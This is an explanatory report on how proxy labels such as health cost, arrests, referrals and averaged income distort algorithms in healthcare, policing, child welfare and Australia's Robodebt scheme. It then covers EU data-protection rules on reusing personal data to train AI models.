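Cost also has practical advantages. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says that it sums up many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Liu and colleagues argue that developers didn't choose it out of naivety, since hospitals collect much of their data to support billing. Many hospitals also have contracts that make them bear part of the financial risk of expensive care, so they have a direct interest in finding costly patients.

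Obermeyer and colleagues accept that total cost was a reasonable label for a programme that is partly meant to save money. But they point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care. In the table, the model trained on total cost found patients with 18.7% of avoidable costs, hardly more than the 18.2% found by the model trained on chronic conditions, and less than the 21.5% found by the model trained on avoidable costs. Avoidable cost was therefore a better label even for a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies.

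Avoidable cost is also an imperfect measure of illness. Black patients in the study made more emergency visits than White patients (0.35 a year against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94), so some of the emergency spending may reflect a lack of earlier care. This error may even be useful in choosing patients for a programme that provides such care, since it would favour people who have lacked it.

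### From need to benefit

The hospital wanted to know which patients would benefit most from the programme, which is a causal question. It assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so need replaced benefit and the question became one of prediction, like deciding whether to take an umbrella. The algorithm then made a second substitution by predicting cost in place of need.

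Liu and colleagues write the two ways of choosing patients as rules. Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without the programme, Y(1) the outcome with it, X the patient's recorded characteristics and t a threshold. Here a higher Y means worse health, so the signs in the second rule are the reverse of theirs:

- By need, enrol the patient if E[Y(0) | X] > t.
- By benefit, enrol the patient if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t.

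Suppose, with invented numbers, that each patient in one group has a 60% chance of an emergency admission this year, and the programme lowers it only to 57% because their disease is too advanced for it to help much. Each patient in a second group has a 30% chance, which the programme lowers to 15% by getting them to take their medication. If the programme used a perfect measure of need to assign 100 places, it would give them to the first group and prevent three admissions. Giving them to the second group would prevent 15.

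The Obermeyer study did not test whether need and benefit diverge this much in real programmes. Its results on uncontrolled blood pressure and diabetes make its case more plausible, since nurses can help patients with both. But because the study compares health at a given score, it shows only that the algorithm treated equally sick people differently. It does not show whether the sickest were the right people to choose.

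*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. Cost misclassified patients' health at very different rates depending on whether they were enrolled in the programme. A correction estimated from all patients may therefore be wrong for those not yet enrolled, who are the people a hospital has to choose among. Because doctors and administrators did not enrol patients at random, the reanalysis can't show whether the programme itself caused the difference, as an experiment could.

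### Who gets a diagnosis

The researchers' preferred label, the number of chronic conditions, has a similar weakness. It comes from diagnoses, and someone who never sees a doctor doesn't get any. Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had already argued in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that a recorded diagnosis reflects who sought care and who was tested, as well as who was ill. They warned that models trained on such records could reproduce or even magnify existing errors.

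If false diagnoses are rare, the argument amounts to a multiplication:

P(diagnosis) = P(ill) × P(seeks care | ill) × P(gets tested | ill and seeks care)

Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease and that the test always detects it. In group A, 90% of the sick seek care and 90% of those get the test, so 8.1% of the group have a diagnosis. In group B, both figures are 70%, so 4.9% have a diagnosis. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly will rate group B's risk about 40% lower, though the disease is equally common in both groups. This is the same label bias that occurs when the label is cost, except that here the label is a diagnosis.

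Doctors' judgement affects the last factor. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that doctors test too many patients for heart attacks and also miss some who should be tested, partly because they give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Money also matters. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) found that models trained on diabetes diagnoses underestimated Americans' risk of diabetes. Its corrected model, which let the chance of a diagnosis depend on health insurance, predicted risk better, but a developer can't work out the size of that correction from the diagnoses alone.

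To measure what medical records miss, researchers need test results from people whom no doctor chose to test. UK Biobank, a British research project, took blood from all its participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. Jeong, Anand and colleagues compared the blood results of 186,449 participants with their medical records in *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026). They also trained models to choose which 10% of the people without a diagnosis to test. One version learned from recorded diagnoses and another from the blood results.

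| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a result in the disease range but no record of the disease | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Finding each case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood results, 15 with the model trained on diagnoses, and 33 with random testing. The usual check, which compares a model's predictions with later diagnoses, would have hidden the problem. Jeong and colleagues trained anaemia models on four kinds of label, and the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had low haemoglobin.

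Some of the missing diagnoses may not have been mistakes. A doctor can reasonably ignore a borderline result, and a single low result may be temporary. Of the people with low haemoglobin who had no diagnosis by a repeat visit a few years later, only 26% were still in the anaemia range. But temporary dips don't explain the models' shortfall, which grew to 48% when the researchers counted only more severe anaemia.

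Some differences between groups were the reverse of what was expected. Among people with undiagnosed anaemia, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to be diagnosed within five years, and the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than the least deprived fifth. Severity did not explain these gaps. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. To find that many, the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diabetes diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range.

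Blood tests can also be biased. Jeong and colleagues note that HbA1c, the standard measure of long-term blood sugar, may be higher in Black and South Asian people than in other people with the same blood sugar. This could explain part of the diabetes gap in the Obermeyer study, but not the gap in blood pressure. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) observes that removing racial bias from one measure of health doesn't guarantee that other measures are free of it, and proposes a statistical model that combines several. Combining measures should help if their errors differ. Cost and diagnosis counts both miss people who rarely see a doctor, so averaging them wouldn't remove that error, but a blood test given to everyone wouldn't share it.

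Cost is still a worse proxy than the alternatives. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed when they have the same illness, the count of chronic conditions understated how sick they were, and the true gap was larger than 26.3%. The British results on anaemia are a reason not to assume that Black patients are underdiagnosed.

### What has changed since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth the day after the study came out. They told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The manufacturer and the researchers had planned to put a better label into a future version, but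 the 84% reduction comes from a trial of the idea, not from hospitals using it. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that algorithms predicting cost as a proxy for health were still widely deployed. This was a general description rather than a count, so some insurers and hospitals may have switched.

Checking a label for bias has become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the records of 1,024 patients were enough for its tool to identify the least biased of the same three labels.

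However, American hospitals will soon have less information to check. From January 2025, federal rules required certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered. These included the make-up of the training data, tests of fairness and results on outside data, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). When the government proposed dropping the disclosures, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label in a letter to the government. The government finalised the change in October 2026, and most of it takes effect at the end of December. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the change as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation.

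The disclosures might not have exposed the problem with Optum's algorithm. They applied to tools offered through certified record software, so an insurer's own algorithm could fall outside them. Even if the disclosures had covered it, a developer could have truthfully reported that the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. A hospital would have found the fault only by asking whether cost was the right thing to predict.

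Since May 2025, a separate federal rule has barred health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools. However, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a reorganisation had made the government's enforcement plans less clear.

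## What happens when arrests, referrals and average income stand in for the facts?

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies rely on records they already hold, as hospitals did when they used cost in place of health need. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only arrests. Child welfare staff want to know whether a child is in danger, but what they have is a history of phone calls and court orders. Australia's welfare agency needed to know what people earned each fortnight, but it had their earnings for the whole year. These agencies can detain people, take their children or demand money from them, so a bad proxy can do more damage than it would in a search engine.

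### Re-arrest and reoffending

American judges often see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. By a 2019 count that Liu and colleagues cite, over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools. Developers usually train them to predict whether the police will arrest the person again within a set period. For a single offence, and ignoring arrests of innocent people,

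P(re-arrest) = P(reoffends) × P(police learn of it | reoffends) × P(arrest | police learn of it)

Two people with the same risk of reoffending will get different scores if they differ on either of the last two factors. Police have a lot of discretion over drug and traffic offences, and ample evidence shows that they arrest members of racial minorities more readily for these. Researchers who check the tools have therefore turned to violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Victim surveys support this choice, since the racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe is close to the mix in arrest records.

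*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this idea using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
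| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gaps in arrest rates are the reverse of those for drug offences, and they come largely from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had about half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

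Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police forces may also differ in how they record crimes.

Suppose a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that the police learn about. The chance of re-arrest is about 10% for the person in Memphis and 22% for the person in Nashville, so a tool trained on arrests from both cities could rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. It would also underestimate the risk from people likely to commit rape, compared with people likely to commit aggravated assault.

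Arrest comes closer to being a valid proxy for murder than for the other four offences, but murders are too rare to train most tools on. For assault, arrest may be good enough for comparing people within one city, but not across cities or types of offence. The study covers only crimes the police knew about, and Americans reported just two in five violent victimisations in 2019. It also doesn't provide a correction factor. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the sample of crimes they used.

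The usual fairness tests can't reveal this problem. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk tool used in Florida, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Defenders replied that people with the same score had similar re-arrest rates, whatever their race. Both sides counted a re-arrest as a new crime, so neither comparison could show where arrests misrepresented actual crime.

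### Software that sends out patrols

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there. PredPol, for years one of the best-known products, divides a city into squares 500 feet across and estimates the crime rate in each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate. Each recorded crime, at time tᵢ, raises the estimate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It doesn't use anyone's race, but it also doesn't account for how much time the police spent in each square.

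Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what this formula would do with drug crimes in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of the police. Combining the survey with census data, they estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But the police records clustered in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. They ran the formula on these records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

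Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in any square the software had flagged, and fed those extra crimes back into the records. The forecasts for flagged squares rose further and further above the rest. Because the 20% was assumed, the result shows that a feedback loop is possible, but not how strong it is in practice.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers several objections. One is that people don't always take drugs at home, where the estimates place them. Lum argues that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. A more serious objection is that PredPol made no forecasts of drug crime. Police have mostly used such software for crimes like burglary, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Lum replies that reports from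 the public are uneven too. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova ran a simulation based on Bogotá and found that districts where victims report a smaller share of crimes get fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warrant.

### How patrols can confirm their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model has one police officer, two districts and an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B.

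1. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with some probability, λ.
3. If so, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but that A starts with three recorded crimes and B with one. The officer goes to A with a probability of 3/4. If the first crime the officer finds is in A, that probability rises to 4/5. If it is in B, the probability falls to 3/5. The first case is three times as likely as the second, so the average probability is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before. Patrols find more crime in A only because they go there more often, and further patrols don't, on average, move the split towards the correct 50%.

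Over many days, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that this value follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers, here 3 and 1, with an average of 75%. A ends up with more than half of the patrols in seven out of eight cases, and with more than nine tenths in about 27% of cases. If the starting records are 300 and 100, A nearly always ends up with close to 75%. Even with equal crime, patrols can drift almost entirely to one district when there are few records, while a large database tends to preserve its initial imbalance.

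If the crime rates differ at all, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% and 11%. A patrol in the 11% district is slightly more likely to produce a record, each record leads the model to send more patrols there, and nothing stops the process.

That theorem describes an infinitely long run. In the plain urn, the second district's records grow roughly in proportion to the first's raised to the power of 1.1. If the two started with equal numbers, the first district's records would have to multiply by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, before the second got 90% of the patrols. The drift is much faster when the crime rates are further apart and old records expire, as they do in PredPol. The researchers simulated this with the two Oakland districts that had the most drug records, giving each record a 1% chance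 of being deleted each day. The busier district had 57% of the pair's estimated drug crime, but within 1,000 days the model was sending it nearly all the patrols.

The researchers correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. When 75% of patrols go to A, the daily chance of a new record is 0.75 × λ × 0.25 in A and 0.25 × λ × 0.75 in B. These are equal, so the urn moves towards an even split. If the crime rates differ, new records arrive in proportion to those rates. The correction works like inverse propensity weighting for clicks, with the chance of a patrol in place of the chance that a searcher sees a result. In simulations, it brought both the urn and PredPol's formula close to the right split, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

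Crimes that residents report need no such correction because the model assumes these reports reflect the true crime rate. Adding them weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it. A department could apply the correction only if it knew which crimes its patrols had discovered, and its data would still reflect any unevenness in what residents report. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district may produce fewer crime records instead of more.

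### Evidence from real patrols

The results from Oakland, Bogotá and the urn come from simulations or mathematics. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomised field trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Every day, officers in each division received a map of 20 small squares to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

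Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts' (326 against 169, adjusted for the number of days). But more crime took place in the algorithm's squares, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Black people made up 56% of those arrested in the algorithm's squares and 49% in the analysts', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise significantly.

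This is reassuring about one kind of forecast, but the trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had biases of their own. It also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found less reassuring results in an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019 its police added burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast. The software kept calculating the old set of squares but stopped sending them to officers, which let Jabri compare similar squares with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares. They also widened the racial gap in arrests for serious violent crime, because arrests of White people fell. The gap in arrests from traffic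 incidents widened too, with signs that arrests of Black people rose.

Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to increase. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. Forecasts based on robbery reports may partly correct themselves because patrols leave fewer robberies to record, while forecasts based on traffic offences would tend to reinforce themselves.

Police in Pittsburgh took this risk into account when they chose where to send extra patrols. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), they used forecasts of serious violence, such as homicide and robbery, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether an officer is nearby. Serious violence fell by 25.3% in the patrolled hot spots, and the researchers found no evidence of excessive arrests. But a RAND Corporation study of a similar tool in Shreveport,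 Louisiana, cited in an article in the AI Incident Database, found no fall in crime.

Giving up the software would not necessarily end the feedback loops. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, which began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crimes were most concentrated, and found that both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, unlike in Oakland, the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, so results from one city don't reliably predict those in another.

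British police use such forecasts too. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a West Midlands Police model for predicting knife crime among its examples of deployed systems, and raises the same concerns about arrest data and feedback.

### Predicting which children will enter foster care

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide which reports about children the county will investigate. They must pass on the most serious allegations, but can choose whether to pass on reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool,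 the first of its kind in child welfare.

The first version predicted whether a child would be referred again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would be moved to foster care within two years if it did. A new referral shows only that somebody contacted the county again. The caller may have seen a child in danger, but may also bear a grudge or watch some families more closely. The second version, introduced in December 2018, dropped the prediction of new referrals and kept the one for foster care.

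The county describes what the score means in several ways. In a statement, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department calls the score the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. On another page with the same title, it refers to "future involvement in child welfare".

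The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is an imperfect proxy for whether the child will be harmed. A child can suffer harm that nobody reports, and a judge can remove a child who would have been safe at home. The score may also help cause the removal it predicts, since a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can produce the evidence for a court order.

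The tool draws on hundreds of pieces of information from the county's records (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Over the years these have included earlier child welfare cases, time in jail and publicly funded mental health care. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects that when families can pay for private treatment, it does not appear in these records. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) raises the broader question of whether such tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

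According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for White children if staff had followed the Allegheny algorithm alone. In the decisions staff actually made, the gap was 9 points. A gap doesn't prove bias, because the true rates of danger may differ between the two groups, but the county's data can't show whether they do.

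The county replies that the tool supports its staff and does not replace their judgement. It also cites an independent ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier practice. The evidence on accuracy is modest. In the 2019 evaluation, led by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University, a somewhat larger share of the children whom staff chose to investigate turned out to need further help, but accuracy may have fallen slightly for the children they screened out. The evaluation measured accuracy using later official records, such as whether the agency opened a case or received another referral, so it tested the tool against the same kind of proxy that it was trained on.

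### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts that many of them did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a simple rule and no machine learning. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which the person reported at the time. The tax office held employers' figures for the whole year. When the two sources disagreed, the government asked the person to explain. If the person didn't supply details, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as actual income.

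Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. Their income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
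|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of A$5,525 for someone who reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging works for people with steady pay all year, but many people who claim unemployment benefits have just lost a job or work irregular hours. It can also miss real debts. Someone on benefits all year who earns A$300 every second fortnight and reports none of it is overpaid A$75 each time, or A$975 in total. Their average income is A$150 a fortnight, low enough that the system would find no debt. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same annual totals would not have solved this.

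In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement between the government and the scheme's victims. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

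### What better facts would have cost

The agencies differed in how much they could have found out.

| Proxy | What was hard or impossible to observe | What the agency could have measured at a price | Who bore the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | Crimes that did not lead to an arrest | Offending in a sample of people, through confidential surveys | Defendants with inflated scores, and victims of people whose scores were too low |
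| Crime that patrols discover | Crime in places without a patrol | Crime rates from victim surveys or from patrols sent at random | Residents of over-policed areas, and victims elsewhere |
| Referral or foster care | Unreported harm, and how a removed child would have fared at home | The safety of a sample of children, through careful independent reviews | Families under needless investigation, and children in danger whom the county overlooked |
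| Average income | Nothing essential, since payslips usually existed | Actual pay in each fortnight, from employers or payslips | People with irregular earnings |

Courts and police could only have estimated the truth from samples, and people do not always answer surveys about their crimes honestly. The Australian government could have checked the facts in each case, because before Robodebt its staff could ask employers for pay records, although this was slow and expensive. Under Robodebt, the government passed much of that work to the people it accused, who had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. The government avoided the cost of checking for a while, but taxpayers later paid for refunds and compensation.

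Welfare agencies also train models on such proxies. Coston describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions trained a model to detect fraudulent claims by predicting which claims contained an inaccuracy. Fraud requires intent, but the label also counted honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the model made more errors for some age and disability groups than for others. The department could have had staff establish intent in a sample of cases before training the model, though that would have taken far longer than finding inaccurate claims.

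## When may data collected for one purpose lawfully train a model for another?

In the European Union, an organisation such as a hospital or welfare agency that collected personal data for one purpose may train a model for another only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the people concerned consent, or a specific law allows it. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, so whether the reuse is lawful there depends mostly on what the organisation promised when it collected the data.

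### Purpose limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Organisations also need a legal basis for any processing, such as consent, a contract or a public task. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats compatibility and legal basis as separate requirements, and reuse has to meet both.

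The law treats only some repurposed data as reused. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) gives the example of a research institute that copies public social media posts to study a dialect. The people who wrote the posts had other aims, but the institute has not changed its purpose, because it collected the posts for research. The question of compatibility arises only if the institute later wants to use them to build a spelling app. By the same logic, when a company scrapes the web to train a chatbot, training is the original purpose. The compatibility rule therefore mainly restricts organisations that already hold data about their own patients, customers or users.

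Scientific research gets special treatment. If an organisation takes appropriate safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where possible, the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with whatever purpose the data originally served. The EDPB's guidelines, which it published in April 2026 for consultation, list six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- verifiable results that the researchers share
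- independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

Companies can qualify. The EDPB accepts, for example, a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits the project to ethical review and publishes the results. It rejects a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing.

The GDPR makes the same presumption for statistics, and training a model is a statistical operation. But the regulation's preamble describes statistical results as aggregates that are not used to support decisions about a particular person. A model that helps decide how long a patient waits would be hard to fit into that description.

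### A hospital and a triage company

Suppose a hospital offers five years of emergency records to a company that wants to build a triage model and sell it to other hospitals. The company does not plan to publish anything, so the project probably isn't research. The patients have not consented and no specific law covers the transfer. The hospital then has to consider the five factors in Article 6(4).

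| Factor | For compatibility | Against compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both concern emergency care | Treating a patient doesn't require building a product |
| Context and relationship | Patients may expect a hospital to learn from its own cases | They confided in a doctor, often with little choice, and did not expect a company to receive the records |
| Nature of the data | – | Health data gets extra protection |
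| Consequences for the patients | The model may improve their care on a later visit | A leak could reveal diagnoses to employers or relatives |
| Safeguards | Codes in place of names, secure servers and a ban on other uses | A rare diagnosis with a date can still identify someone |

The regulation doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries, so careful lawyers could disagree. If the hospital sent named records to the company, the transfer would very probably be incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The case for compatibility would be much stronger if the hospital kept coded records on its own servers and trained a model for its own emergency department, because the purposes would be closer and no one outside the hospital would see the data.

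A British case from before the GDPR shows how much the relationship matters. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The app was meant for patient care, but the patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used to test it.

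The company could instead turn its project into research by writing a protocol, bringing in independent researchers and publishing the results. According to the EDPB, neither the hospital nor the company would then need to apply the compatibility test. They would still need a legal basis and an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data, and they would have to comply with any stricter national rules. The exception that allowed the hospital to use the data for treatment may not cover research.

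A newer law, the European Health Data Space, will offer another route from March 2029. Companies will be able to apply to a public body for access to health records, and training algorithms is one of the permitted purposes. The work has to take place in a secure environment, and patients can opt out. The hospital and the company would rely on that law instead of arguing that training is compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected.

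### How regulators and a German court have treated AI training

In 2024 the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the big American technology companies in Europe, asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. Much of the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concerns legitimate interest, a legal basis that does not require anyone's permission. A developer that relies on it has to pass a test with three steps:

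1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The developer must need the data, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal.
3. People's own interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, given where they posted the data, the privacy settings there and whether they even know it is online.

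The opinion says that the compatibility test in Article 6(4) may be relevant but does not cover it further. It therefore only partly answers whether a company may train a model on data its users supplied years ago for another purpose.

The EDPB also considered whether unlawful training makes a model's later use unlawful. It found that models are not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract personal data from them. If a model still contains such data, a company that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the original breach does not make its later use unlawful. Regulators can still penalise the breach and, in some cases, order the developer to delete the model. However, a developer that expects only a fine may find it worthwhile to train the model unlawfully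 and anonymise it afterwards.

The best-known court decision came soon afterwards, on 23 May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. A German consumer organisation had asked the court to block the training, which Meta had announced would start on 27 May. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. When weighing users' interests, it considered that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta removed details such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private.

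This was a preliminary ruling after a brief examination, so another court could decide differently after a full trial. The opt-out also gives little protection to people who appear in other users' posts, since they may not know the posts exist.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR's rules on research and on AI.

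Under the GDPR, research is currently presumed "not" incompatible with the original purpose. According to Bird & Bird's *The data omnibus*, the proposal would instead state that research is compatible and make clear that the Article 6(4) test is unnecessary. By itself this changes little, because the EDPB already reads the law that way. The proposed definition of scientific research matters more. It covers technological development that applies existing knowledge in new ways, and it allows a commercial aim. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the two changes together could let companies develop AI on a large scale under exemptions meant for public-interest research.

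Members of the European Parliament also disagree about whether training AI can count as scientific research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, describes amendments that would confirm that it can and others that would exclude it. The two members in charge of the proposal have put forward opposing definitions, one modelled on the OECD's broad notion of research and development and the other limited to independent work in the public interest. Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers and libraries, would prefer a definition to leaving courts to decide case by case.

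A separate new article would allow organisations to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that developers often rely on this basis already, but its use has been legally contested. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), want the article refined. *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation" that would open decades of chats and posts to AI companies with almost no limits.

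That prediction depends on how courts would read the article. It provides a legal basis, but a company with twenty years of messages would also have to show that training is compatible with the purpose it collected them for. If courts decided that the new article also establishes compatibility, noyb would be largely right. Users would keep a right to object, though noyb points out that they already have it.

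None of this is law yet. The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The GDPR protects the people in a dataset, and the EU's AI Act also protects the people a model makes predictions about. Article 10 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop them or have them developed. High-risk uses include emergency triage, hiring, credit scoring and many decisions about welfare benefits.

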